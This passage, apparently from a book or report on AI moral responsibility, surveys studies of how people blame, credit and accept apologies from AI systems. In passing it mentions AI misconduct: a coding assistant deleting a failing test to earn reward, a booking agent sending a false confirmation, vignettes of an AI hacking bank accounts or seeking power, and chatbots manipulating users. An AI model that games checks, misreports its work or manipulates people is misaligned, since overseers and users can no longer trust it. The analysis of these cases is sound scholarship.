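The arguments for requiring consciousness don't all rule out the same kinds of responsibility. Sparrow's argument is about punishment, so even if it succeeds, it counts only against accountability. The zombie Nadia could still be inconsiderate, and Tom could fittingly judge her to be. He could also ask why she went to the coast and expect her real reasons. She might even owe him a lift to his next appointment, because she could make up for his loss without suffering. But she couldn't deserve to suffer,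 and Tom couldn't fittingly demand that she feel what she had done to him. She would be similar to Shoemaker's psychopath, whose cruelty is attributable to him although he isn't accountable for it.

Véliz's argument would rule out much more. If a being that feels nothing can't value anything, the zombie has no good or ill will to show in her conduct and no moral reasons to give Tom when he asks, so she isn't responsible in any of the three senses. This stronger conclusion depends on the claim that the zombie's incomplete understanding exempts her from responsibility, which is the weakest part of Véliz's case. The narrower requirement is easier to defend, since deserved suffering requires a being that can suffer. Semler allows for that requirement when she says that her argument won't convince people whose theories of responsibility give emotions a central place.

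### What would settle the matter

No experiment could show whether responsibility requires consciousness, because a philosophical zombie, which has no experiences, would behave exactly as a conscious person does. To answer the question, someone would have to explain what experience contributes to moral understanding. If it contributes something that affects conduct, such as an ability to recognise unfamiliar kinds of harm, researchers could test machines for that ability without asking whether they were conscious. If the contribution made no difference to conduct, no one could tell from a machine's behaviour that it was missing.

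Even if everyone agreed that consciousness was required, they would still have to find out which machines have it. A language model's answer to that question is weak evidence. Models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their feelings, so a model could write convincingly about pain whether or not it had any. Developers can also train a model to claim or deny feelings. Jack Lindsey's experiment with planted concepts avoids part of this problem because researchers can compare a model's report with what they planted. But an accurate report would show that the model can use information about its own states, which is closer to access consciousness than to felt experience, and a zombie could do the same without feeling anything.

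Other researchers look for features in AI systems that are important according to scientific theories of consciousness. In global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, so researchers can check whether an AI system has a similar arrangement. But the theories conflict, and their evidence comes mostly from humans and other animals. The method also assumes that the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. Véliz suspects that only beings with biological bodies may be able to feel, since a racing heart and sweating skin are part of how people experience excitement and fear. Anyone who shares her suspicion won't accept that having a global workspace is enough to make a computer conscious.

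A test would also have to detect whether a machine can feel pain. A machine might see red as people do and still find nothing painful, and neither Véliz nor Sparrow would then count it as responsible.

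## How people in fact blame AI systems

People already blame machines, although nobody can yet test whether machines have the experiences that responsibility may require. In 2020 Stanford's medical centre used an algorithm to decide who would get its first COVID-19 vaccines. Only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians got a dose, while some administrators and remote workers made the list. The centre's leaders apologised and pointed to "very complex algorithms". Residents protested and chanted "Algorithm sucks". The chant leaves it unclear whether they blamed the algorithm or the people who had relied on it.

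Researchers usually study such reactions by asking participants to read a vignette, a short story about a harm, and rate how much blame each party deserves. The ratings depend heavily on what kind of machine the story describes and on who else could be blamed.

### A person, a company and a robot

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, told the same story about three culprits. Jarvis manages the potato fields of a farming company and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. In some versions Jarvis is an employee, in others a subcontracting firm, and in others a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence, who can take his own decisions". Jarvis either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Either a dry season leaves many people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertiliser and nobody suffers. Each of 513 American participants read one of the twelve versions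 and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

Participants thought the action was wrong only if Jarvis knew, and whether Jarvis was a human employee, a firm or a robot made almost no difference to that judgment. They blamed the firm about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. With the other factors set aside, Jarvis's knowledge explained about 22% of the variation in blame, and the type of agent about 4%.

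Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, although people tend to blame human culprits more when the outcome is worse. Stuart and Kneer suspect that real victims make participants look for a human being who is "really" responsible. But the effect was statistically significant only when the robot knew about the pollution, and then only barely (p = 0.047). If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about one time in twenty. They also made many comparisons, so the effect needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

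Participants might have meant "knew" loosely, as people do when they say a phone knows where they are. To check, Stuart and Kneer showed participants four wordings on one screen: Jarvis knew, Jarvis "knew" in scare quotes, Jarvis had information, and Jarvis was aware. Participants didn't prefer the cautious wordings for the robot. This is some evidence that they weren't speaking loosely, though many of them had already read in the story that the robot knew.

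Other experiments have given mixed results. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports that people often blame artificial agents less than human ones, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. It also notes that seeing a harm makes people look for a culprit, so they may blame an agent because it is the only one a study offers. Stuart and Kneer asked only about Jarvis, not about the farming company, which in the robot version had put a robot in charge of its fields.

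### Which kinds of responsibility people assign

People can also mean different things by the same rating of blame, so Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked about eight kinds of responsibility separately. They used real cases from Florida involving COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. In one study (200 participants), an AI program or a human judge advised another judge on bail. In the other (194 participants), the program or a human judge made the decision, although no real court had handed bail decisions to a program. Each participant read eight cases, four with a human and four with the program, and rated how much they agreed with statements about that adviser or decision-maker.

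| Kind of responsibility | What participants agreed or disagreed with | The AI program compared with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Protecting the defendant's rights is its job | Lower |
| Authority | It is in charge of the matter | Lower |
| Power | It has the skills needed | Lower |
| Obligation | It should make sure the rights are protected | Lower |
| Answerability | It should justify its advice or decision | Slightly lower as adviser, similar as decision-maker |
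| Cause | Its advice or decision led to the outcome | Similar |
| Blame | It deserves blame for a bad outcome | Similar |
| Liability | It should compensate those harmed | Similar |

Participants agreed most strongly that humans and programs should justify themselves. They agreed least with the statements about blame and compensation, and they blamed the program and the judge about equally, but neither very much. The statements about rights were matched by statements about preventing reoffending, and Lima and colleagues treat praise as the positive counterpart of blame.

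Participants thought the program had less of a duty and less skill than a judge, yet blamed it about as much. Lima and colleagues suggest that blame starts from causation, and participants thought the program and the judge had contributed equally to the outcome. But on the theory of blame they cite, people judging an unintentional harm also ask whether the agent should and could have prevented it. The program scored lower on both, so the theory seems to predict less blame for it. Perhaps some participants "blamed" the program only in the sense that people blame a flat tyre for making them late. Participants also gave similar answers about compensation for the program and the judge, although a program has no money, which suggests they weren't thinking hard about what it could do.

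These participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. They also judged a program that produces risk scores, which is very different from an agent that can write a justification when asked.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested whether people blame an AI system more when they think it has a mind. She collected her data in January and February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first of three studies, 180 participants each read three stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled pictures of African American men as gorillas. They rated on a seven-point scale how far the AI could plan, make intentional decisions, feel emotions and so on, then divided 100% of the responsibility among four parties. On average the programmer got about 40%, the company 35%, the government 17% and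 the AI 8%. Participants gave the AI about four percentage points more for each extra point in their rating of its mind.

This was only a correlation, so in the second study Joo changed how the AI was described. Some of the 163 participants read about a plain program that, for example, ranked medical workers for vaccination. Others read that the AI was called Tay and was a tall 30-year-old who liked hiking, coffee and *Star Wars*. Those who read about Tay rated the AI's fault at 3.0 out of 7, compared with 2.4 among those who read about the plain program. In the third study, 101 participants read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Those who read that it was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and played the guitar gave it 10% of the responsibility, compared with 6% among those who read that it was just an algorithm.

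So describing an AI as if it were human raises the blame it receives, although its share stays small. Tay's height and favourite film have nothing to do with whether the AI could have ordered the list fairly. If details like these increase blame, a company can influence how much blame its product attracts by giving it a name and a personality.

Giving an AI product a gender may also affect how people blame it. In *Who is responsible?*, Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue that people may expect a robot with a woman's voice to smooth things over after an error, blame it disproportionately if it doesn't, and then treat women the same way. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment of its own. It cites a study in which male participants liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but didn't like female robots that did the same. It also quotes journalists who called Amazon's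 Alexa "hysterical" when it malfunctioned. This evidence is about liking and stereotypes, so the claim about blame remains a hypothesis, and Stedtler and Leventi call for research on it.

### Whether blame moves off people

Critics of blaming machines worry most that it lets people escape responsibility. In Joo's third study, the company's share of responsibility fell from 29% to 23% when the AI had a name and a hobby. But Joo advises caution about this shift because participants had to make the shares add up to 100%, so a larger share for the AI meant a smaller one for someone else. The result was also only just significant, on a test that looked for a difference in one direction only, which weakens the evidence further. In the second study, participants rated each party's fault separately, and the company's rating didn't fall. It was 6.0 out of 7 with Tay and 5.6 without, a difference that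 could easily be due to chance.

In 2017, Lufthansa's fares rose after a rival went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's federal cartel office replied that companies can't hide behind algorithms. Prompted by this dispute, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran an experiment with real money to test whether people can avoid blame this way.

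Between February and May 2019, Feier and colleagues had 149 participants at a German university solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether to rely on their own answers or hand the job to a stand-in. If a randomly chosen answer was correct, another participant got a bonus. The stand-in was a fellow participant for some people and, for the rest, an algorithm programmed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants also judged the person who had made this choice on their behalf. Without knowing what had happened, they said how much they would add to or take from that person's pay in each possible case, up to €4.

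Participants were generous on average, even after failures. They would give €0.85 to someone whose own answer had failed and €1.30 to someone who had delegated to an algorithm that failed, a significant difference (p = 0.041). When the task was delegated to a person instead, the amounts were €0.73 and €0.83, and the difference wasn't significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can shift blame for a bad outcome by delegating to a machine, but not by delegating to another person.

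This doesn't quite follow. One difference can be significant and another not, even when the two don't reliably differ from each other, and the paper reports no direct test of whether they do. After a success, people who delegated to the algorithm also received slightly more than those who relied on themselves (€2.70 compared with €2.38). That gap wasn't significant, but it is nearly as large as the one after a failure, so participants may just have approved of using the algorithm. They also couldn't penalise the algorithm itself. The experiment therefore measures leniency towards a person, and the blame that person avoided may not have shifted to the machine.

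Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, found a much larger shift. Each of the 300 participants, aged 18 to 35, read one of three stories about a legal decision that turned out badly. The AI either searched for documents, drafted a recommendation that a human reviewer could change, or did most of the analysis while the reviewer looked for obvious procedural errors. As the AI's role grew, participants' rating of its responsibility rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8 out of 7, while their rating of the reviewer's fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9.

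Participants rated the AI and the reviewer separately, so a need for the ratings to add up to a fixed total can't explain this trade-off. But the reviewer also did less and had less control in the later stories, and blaming him less may be fair. A scapegoat takes blame that belongs to someone else, so a study of scapegoating has to keep the human's contribution the same, as Joo's experiments did. Liu and Li changed the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and his chances to intervene all at once, and they say they can't separate the effects.

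People also have a motive to blame AI systems for their own mistakes. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* reports that students who could use ChatGPT tended to take credit for correct answers and hold the AI responsible for errors. Having them reflect on their reliance on ChatGPT reduced this bias.

### Agents that choose their own methods

In most of these studies, people imagined something unlike Tom's booking agent. The scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) are closer to it. In the first study, 50 people from Britain and the United States read about a user who tells an AI system to make money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and the user's at 45. The second study, with about 160 people, varied who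 made which decisions.

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both | 73 | 49 |

Participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the hacking. In the third version, the AI decides by itself to seek power and wants money for that purpose, but participants blamed the user about as much as in the second. They may have thought the user was wrong to run such a system at all, or they may have chosen a number near the middle because they weren't sure.

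Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so the AI gave the instruction and the human did the hacking. Participants consistently judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. This fits Stuart and Kneer's finding that a robot gets somewhat less blame than a person for the same act. A machine can get more blame than its user when it makes the worse choice, but people still seem to hold humans to a higher standard.

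The first two studies did not give participants a company to blame. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw it as a major cause of the harm. Adding the developer also lowered their causal ratings of the user but not of the AI, so users may benefit when people consider the developer. The result suggests that people can hold a machine and its maker responsible together, without treating responsibility as a fixed amount to divide between them.

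Chatbot users show a similar split when a chatbot manipulates them. In one scenario from *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), about a chatbot with opaque reasoning, 13 participants held the model responsible, 11 the company and 2 the user. Some participants blamed both the model and the company. When people didn't notice the manipulation or thought it was normal, they were more likely to hold the model or the user responsible. A company may therefore escape blame most easily when its product manipulates people subtly.

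### Living with an AI companion

For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, De Ruiter (2026) interviewed 11 people with AI companions who, unlike people reading vignettes, had something at stake. Six had a companion on Replika, an app built for this purpose, and five had one on ChatGPT. Eight regarded the relationship as romantic, and three thought of the companion as a friend. De Ruiter interviewed each person twice between June and October 2025, three to eight weeks apart, and gave them pseudonyms.

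Users moved back and forth between reactive and objective attitudes, sometimes within a sentence. Tim says he continued with "it" because it functions well, and then that he feels deep affection for "her". He says he loves her but, oddly for someone describing a partner, he also calls the relationship the perfect solution for his situation in life.

Some users became more involved with their AI companions through conflict. When Chloe's companion said something hurtful, she could have pressed a button to get a different reply. Instead she asked whether it really saw her that way, because she feels that she is speaking with "someone there". Chloe quarrelled with her companion even though she knows it is an algorithm. Strawson thought nobody could quarrel with another while taking a wholly objective attitude towards them.

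Conflict pushed others back towards the objective attitude. Georgia sometimes gets angry when her companion tells her things that are untrue, but she reminds herself that its main goal is to strengthen their relationship. She then gives it leeway that she wouldn't give a human, which is close to an exemption. She adds that the problem is partly hers if she forgets what she is dealing with, so she ends up criticising herself, although a company designed the companion.

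Sabrina says she is "more forgiving" when ChatGPT forgets something than when her husband does. If he forgets, she assumes that he wasn't paying attention or interested. If ChatGPT forgets, she knows that she has started a new conversation and that the software didn't save the information. De Ruiter points out that one can forgive only what one believes was a culpable wrong, so this isn't really forgiveness. Sabrina thinks that the forgetting shows no lack of concern, so she is excusing ChatGPT, much as Tom would excuse Nadia if a lorry had hit her car. But the lorry would be an excuse for one occasion, while ChatGPT's limits apply every time, so its excuse begins to look like an exemption, at least where memory is concerned.

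Some users also felt guilty about how they treated their companions. Lisa, a student, felt bad about ordering her ChatGPT friend to summarise an article, and about not sending a separate thank-you because she had a limited number of messages. John felt guilty when he fell asleep before telling his companion about his day. Chloe coaxed her companion into an erotic conversation despite the app's warnings, and apologised to it the next morning for pushing its boundaries.

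De Ruiter thinks such feelings suggest that some users partly include their companions in the moral community. That may be right, but feeling guilty towards something only requires seeing it as a moral patient. Chloe's hurt is better evidence that a user sees a companion as a moral agent, because she was responding to an attitude she thought her companion might have towards her.

It is also unclear how literally to take Lisa's guilt. She may be worried about what kind of friend she is, or she may be playing make-believe, as people do with characters in a novel. De Ruiter doubts that either explanation is complete, partly because Lisa says her companion "really won't feel that bad", as if it might feel a little bad. But Lisa also says she is only imagining that it will feel bad, and a few words from an interview aren't enough to tell which she believes.

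Interviews with eleven people can't show how common any of this is, as de Ruiter acknowledges. Most responded to calls on social media, including in online groups for people with AI companions, and all regarded their companion as important in their lives. Some said they took part to share positive experiences. The interviewers also asked directly about feelings such as guilt, which may have prompted some of the answers. But the interviews do show that knowing how a companion works doesn't always stop a user from resenting it or feeling guilty towards it.

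### From blaming to deserving blame

*Rethinking personhood and agency* emphasises that how people respond to AI is a separate question from how they should respond. Stuart and Kneer agree that their results don't settle whether machines are proper targets of blame. But they add that widespread blame would eventually gain moral and legal significance, because people often decide who is blameworthy "in the court of public opinion". Public opinion can affect who gets punished, but it doesn't follow that those who are punished deserve it.

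The vignettes also stipulate much of what philosophers dispute. Participants read that the robot Jarvis knows about the pollution and can make his own decisions, and then say how much blame he deserves. In effect, they judge whether a machine would be to blame if it knew and chose. Their answers suggest that people don't reserve blame for human beings. Keshet could accept all these results and reply that language models don't meet this condition, because they don't know or choose anything.

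The findings bear more directly on whether blaming machines is useful, which depends partly on whether it takes pressure off people. So far, experiments that keep the human's role fixed have found small shifts of blame from people to machines, or none. They haven't tested what happens when a company uses lawyers and a likeable chatbot to try to shift blame away from itself.

To help determine whether blaming an AI system is fitting, researchers could explain to participants how an agent produced a false confirmation like the one Tom received, and then check whether they still blamed it. If they stopped, that would suggest their blame had rested on a misunderstanding. If they continued, their blame might still be a mistake, just as people still see one line in an optical illusion as longer than another after they have measured both and found them equal.

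## Whether an AI system can earn praise

People can lose jobs or friends when they are blamed unfairly, which is one reason philosophers set demanding conditions for blame. Praise usually does its target no harm. If Tom thanks his AI booking agent for finding him an earlier appointment, he isn't treating it unfairly, whether or not it can suffer. So an AI system might qualify for praise more easily than for blame.

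But praise has conditions too. People mostly keep it for those who show good will, make an effort or achieve something difficult. Tom would owe Nadia thanks for driving him to the hospital through a snowstorm, but less if she was going there anyway. Praise can also be unfair to a third party who did the work.

### Results, agents and reward signals

Tom can call the new appointment excellent without praising anyone, just as he might call the weather excellent. If he says the agent was thoughtful to look for an earlier date, he is praising it and implying that the result shows something good about the agent. He might also press a thumbs-up button. If the developer uses his rating in training, it contributes to a reward signal, the score that guides changes to the model's parameters.

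A reward signal can be high when praise isn't fitting. Suppose the software that trained Leila's coding assistant checked only whether the remaining tests passed. Deleting a failing test would then have earned the highest reward. Praise can also be fitting when no reward is possible, as when people praise Mozart, who is dead. So if a developer rewarded a model for helpful answers, that helps explain why the model gives them but doesn't settle whether it deserves praise for them.

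If a healthcare robot could show good will, as Altehenger, Menges and Schulte think, people could fittingly praise it for that. Praise for achievement may be easier for a machine to earn, because it doesn't seem to require good will. A spiteful chess champion, for example, still deserves praise for her chess.

### The achievement gap

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion of the board game Go, by four games to one. Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, use the match to introduce a wider problem, the achievement gap. A machine may produce a result that people value, but that no human can claim as their own achievement. They regard this gap as the positive counterpart of a responsibility gap.

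They judge an achievement by four things:

- how valuable the result is;
- how far the person brought it about by something other than luck (a lottery winner hasn't achieved her wealth);
- what it cost her in effort, time or stress;
- whether she did it voluntarily.

The last two add to an achievement but aren't essential. An opera that Mozart wrote easily may be as great an achievement as one that a lesser composer struggled over, and running a marathon at gunpoint is still an achievement.

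Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to weaken the first three conditions. Suppose an algorithm takes over designing a car from a team of engineers, who now only build it. Their remaining work is less valuable and takes less thought, and the good design is no longer due to them. Even people who supervise machines can lose credit for the results. AlphaGo learned tactics that surprised its designers, so Danaher and Nyholm don't think the designers were responsible for its particular winning moves.

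This argument is convincing about the moves, but building a program that could beat Lee was a different kind of achievement. Automation can remove one kind of achievement and create another, so a gap in one area doesn't show that people will achieve less overall. In a reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, Tigard shares the concern about meaningful work but thinks the claim about gaps rests on several conceptual ambiguities. Danaher and Nyholm suggest some remedies, such as letting factory workers carve their own designs on machine-made furniture or treating achievements as the work of teams, though they admit that talk of teamwork may seem empty to someone with a marginal job.

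If no human achieved AlphaGo's winning moves, perhaps AlphaGo did. Danaher and Nyholm's definition of achievement excludes this because it counts only the outcomes of human activity. Their four conditions for achievement exclude it less clearly. AlphaGo didn't win by luck. It sacrificed nothing to win and didn't volunteer to play, but neither sacrifice nor voluntariness is essential.

But a knife's sharpness also explains a clean cut, and people credit the cook or the knife-maker. Even if nobody else can take credit for a move, it doesn't follow that AlphaGo can. Unlike the knife, AlphaGo selects each move by comparing it with others. Whether that makes the good play AlphaGo's own, in the sense attributability requires, is the same question that divides Keshet from the functionalists.

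### Less credit but no less blame

Suppose Omar asks a language model for a leaflet on booking patient transport and barely reads it before printing it. If the leaflet gives the wrong phone number and patients miss their appointments, he is to blame because he was careless, but he deserves little credit if the leaflet is excellent, because he put little effort into it.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that this asymmetry holds for generative AI in general. People can deserve blame just for being reckless or negligent, which takes no skill. Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, and a language model lets people produce good text with little of these. The paper concludes that workers who rely on such models may bear the blame for bad results while earning less credit for good ones.

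The argument is about how little the person contributes. Omar would deserve no more credit if he had copied an excellent leaflet from another company, but he would deserve a good deal if he had spent a week correcting the model's drafts.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested public opinion on this with 1,802 people in Britain, the United States, China and Singapore between July and September 2023. Each participant read about Robin, who wrote a blog post without AI, with a standard language model, or with a "personalised" one trained further on Robin's earlier writing. Robin skimmed the post and published it, and it then did a lot of good or harm. Participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in the average rating compared with the version without AI.

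| | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

The only statistically significant changes are the falls in credit with a standard model, in all three countries, and both British rises in blame. In Singapore, a programming error spoiled the version without AI, but participants gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one.

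These results support the asymmetry, mainly because using a standard model reduced credit without reducing blame. Participants also gave more blame than credit in every version, but this is weaker evidence because the gap appeared even without AI, and Earp and colleagues caution that the two scales may not be comparable. Participants may have given more credit with the personalised model because Robin's past effort had shaped it, but the ratings can't confirm this.

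The experiment's questions were only about Robin, so the results don't show whether participants thought the lost credit belonged to the model, to its developer or to nobody. They suggest that people who admit to using AI may lose credit for good work, which gives them a reason to hide that they used it.

### A disputed discovery

The AI company Anthropic announced on 23 September 2026, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, that its model Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system with only high-level direction from the company's scientists. CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and scientists have turned it into a tool for editing genes.

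The scientists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, about 950 Claude agents examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and picked out 20 promising ones. One agent flagged a row of repeated DNA sequences and identified their resemblance to CRISPR. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them and searched the literature for earlier descriptions.

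Anthropic is claiming less than the discovery of an enzyme. Other researchers had already identified the enzyme, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Claude apparently recognised that the repeats and an additional protein were part of a larger system, whose function is still unknown.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same thing and had been sharing its research with Claude, The Irish Times reported in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He told elDiarioAR, in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, that the group had identified the sequences in 2022 but hadn't published the results. Claude had had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's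 shared folders and emails with collaborators.

Mestre says he can't show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it's more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic has said it didn't train Claude on users' conversations, and NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that the company used his unpublished work.

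The Copenhagen scientists need only dated records describing the same repeats to show that they found the system first. They don't have to prove that anyone copied them, because two groups can both deserve credit for finding something independently. They could claim a share of the credit for Claude's finding only if they showed that their work reached Claude through training, or reached the people who set up the search. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's training data, so an independent auditor would probably have to confirm whether it included their work.

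Independent discovery is at least believable. The Insider reported in *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* that both groups analysed data from the same 2022 experiment. Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

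For the credit to go to Claude, Anthropic would have to release the full instructions, the data as the agents received it, and the logs of every search, including those that found nothing. These could show whether the agent singled out the repeats or somebody pointed it towards them. Anthropic would also have to rule out luck, since one of 950 agents may come across something by chance. Repeating the search on other families of enzymes would show how often it turns up anything that specialists consider worth pursuing. Even then, it would be unclear whether the praise belonged to that one agent, to all 950 or to the model they share.

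Evidence that Anthropic's scientists steered Claude closely would shift credit from Claude to them. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist quoted by Scripps News, points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and he thinks AI is good at "grunt work" under expert direction. Gustavo Sudre, a professor at King's College London, gives the agents more credit because they had to judge what was interesting in the data. Even if he is right, the company deserves credit for building the system, and its scientists for the laboratory tests. Praise for Claude also advertises Anthropic's product, so the company has a motive to play down its staff's work.

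### Why journals refuse AI authors

Peter Yoon, a scientist, is the lead author on Anthropic's paper. If the result turns out to be wrong, other biologists will expect him and his co-authors to explain the error or retract the paper.

Medical journals make this expectation part of the definition of an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends four criteria for authorship: helping to design the research or to analyze or interpret the data, helping to draft the paper, approving the final version, and being accountable for its accuracy and integrity. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues thought that language models could arguably meet the first two. A model could write that it approves the final version, but that wouldn't commit it to standing behind the research. It also couldn't be accountable, which is why *Nature* and *Science* prohibited AI authors.

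AI agents can now answer detailed questions about their work, but the rule against AI authorship also rests on an author's responsibilities after publication. If readers find an error two years later, a human author has to help correct the record, and her reputation may suffer. By then, an AI agent's developer may have withdrawn the model, and nobody could hold its replacement responsible for what the old one wrote.

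The rule still allows AI systems some kinds of credit. Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommend that authors acknowledge a model that made a substantial contribution, as they would a person who helped but didn't qualify as an author. They also note that under copyright law a work may have no author if the human contribution is too small. So journals and courts can recognise that a machine produced something valuable without treating it as responsible for the work.

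Whether an AI system can earn praise without being accountable depends on what the praise is for. People praise a six-year-old for playing the violin well, though they wouldn't hold her accountable as they would an adult. An AI system could earn praise for its skill in the same way, if the skill is its own.

Praising an AI agent for good will also leaves it open to criticism. If Tom calls his agent honest for admitting that a booking failed, he implies that the admission shows something about the agent. He then can't dismiss every false confirmation as a malfunction, because a lie would count against its honesty. But he needn't think that the agent deserves punishment or owes him amends. This kind of praise therefore requires attributability but not accountability.

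Owing someone gratitude may also require that they be a moral patient, someone who can be wronged. Tom would wrong Nadia if he took her drive through the snowstorm for granted. However well his agent had served him, he could wrong it by being ungrateful only if it were a moral patient too.

To be consistent, a company that calls its model a discoverer when the results are good can't call it a mere tool when similar work goes wrong.

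## Whether an AI system can apologise and make amends

An AI agent usually apologises when its work goes wrong, often more fluently than a person would. Tom's booking agent said sorry as soon as he complained about the missed appointment. Nadia's apology had mattered to him. Whether the agent's apology could matter in the same way depends on what an apology requires.

### What a full apology contains

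In a 2008 book, the philosopher Nick Smith lists twelve features of what he calls a categorical apology, the weightiest kind. At the other extreme is the rote apology, such as a bank's recording that apologises for the delay to a caller on hold. In *Chatbot apologies* (2025), Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz use this scale to judge chatbots. They don't go through all twelve features, but their arguments suggest roughly these answers for a current language model.

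| Feature of a categorical apology | Can a chatbot meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. It acknowledges the facts | Yes, if it gets them right |
| 2. It accepts responsibility for the wrong | In words only |
| 3. It comes from the party responsible | Only if the chatbot isn't exempt |
| 4. It names the real harms and not just lesser ones | In words |
| 5. It identifies the moral principles broken | Sometimes, and perhaps reliably in future |
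| 6. The apologiser shares those principles | Doubtful |
| 7. It recognises the victim as a moral agent | In words only |
| 8. It expresses unconditional regret | In words only |
| 9. It reaches the victim | Yes |
| 10. The apologiser commits to reform and redress | Not without lasting memory |
| 11. The apologiser has sincere intentions | No, if it has no intentions |
| 12. The apologiser feels sorrow, guilt or sympathy | Not as far as anyone knows |

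Nick Smith treats the list of features as an ideal, so an apology can lack several of them and still be genuine. His account implies only that chatbots can't give the weightiest apologies. Magnus and colleagues make the stronger argument that a chatbot can't give more than a rote apology, however well worded.

Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can apologise, partly because apologising is an act and not a report. An umpire who calls a ball out makes it out, but only because she has the standing to do so. Someone who apologises likewise takes a stance towards the person she wronged, and she must see herself as the one who did it. Magnus and colleagues doubt that a chatbot can have this kind of first-person belief, because it learned to write "I" from text in which other people did. That isn't enough to support their conclusion, since children also learn to say sorry by copying others.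 An AI agent can also check a log of the commands it issued, which lets it tell its own mistakes from someone else's, though it doesn't give the agent a first-person belief.

Chatbots often fail to make that distinction. In October 2024 a user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that one of its earlier answers had cost him $130. Copilot said it was really sorry, then asked what the answer had been about. A person who apologised to everyone who complained, whether or not she had done anything wrong, would be trying to smooth things over, and her apologies would soon mean very little.

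Some philosophers think it can be useful to pretend that a chatbot makes assertions. Stargazers similarly use "Orion's belt" to find real stars without believing in the hunter, and a chatbot's pretended assertion may lead a user to a real fact. Magnus and colleagues argue that a pretended apology doesn't lead to anything real, because it only invites the user to imagine an attitude in the chatbot.

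They allow that this could change. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse mistakes, and refused to apologise when it hadn't made a mistake, users could learn something from its apologies. A better chatbot might also signal credibly that it would avoid similar errors. They still don't think it would feel remorse or take responsibility, and they warn that users might believe it did. But they accept that the benefits of elaborate apologies might one day outweigh this risk.

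### The promise not to do it again

The tenth feature matters most to someone who has to deal with the offender again. In Nick Smith's account, the apologiser keeps showing her commitment over her lifetime by "resisting opportunities and temptations to reoffend". Nadia does this if her friend offers another day at the coast next spring and she remembers her promise to drive Tom.

A system without lasting memory can't keep such a promise. Magnus and colleagues point out that free versions of chatbots often lack memory, that users may switch it off for privacy, and that some users don't know whether their chatbot has it. Tom could easily assume that his agent's promise to check every booking is permanent, when it lasts only until he closes the window.

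A saved note would help by reminding the model of the promise, but the model may still fail to act on the note, just as it may fail to follow any other instruction.

The company that runs the product can do more to prevent a repeat. It could stop the agent from reporting a booking until the software has received a confirmation number, and the developer could train the next version on cases like Tom's. If the company promises Tom that this won't happen again, it has the means to keep that promise, and he knows whom to hold responsible if it doesn't.

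But a fix of the first kind takes away the opportunity to do wrong without reforming the agent, whereas Nick Smith wants the apologiser to have the opportunity and resist it. If Nadia's friend sold the house at the coast, Tom could rely on her a little more, but he wouldn't conclude that she had changed. Retraining comes closer to reform because it changes how the model itself behaves, though somebody else decides to do it.

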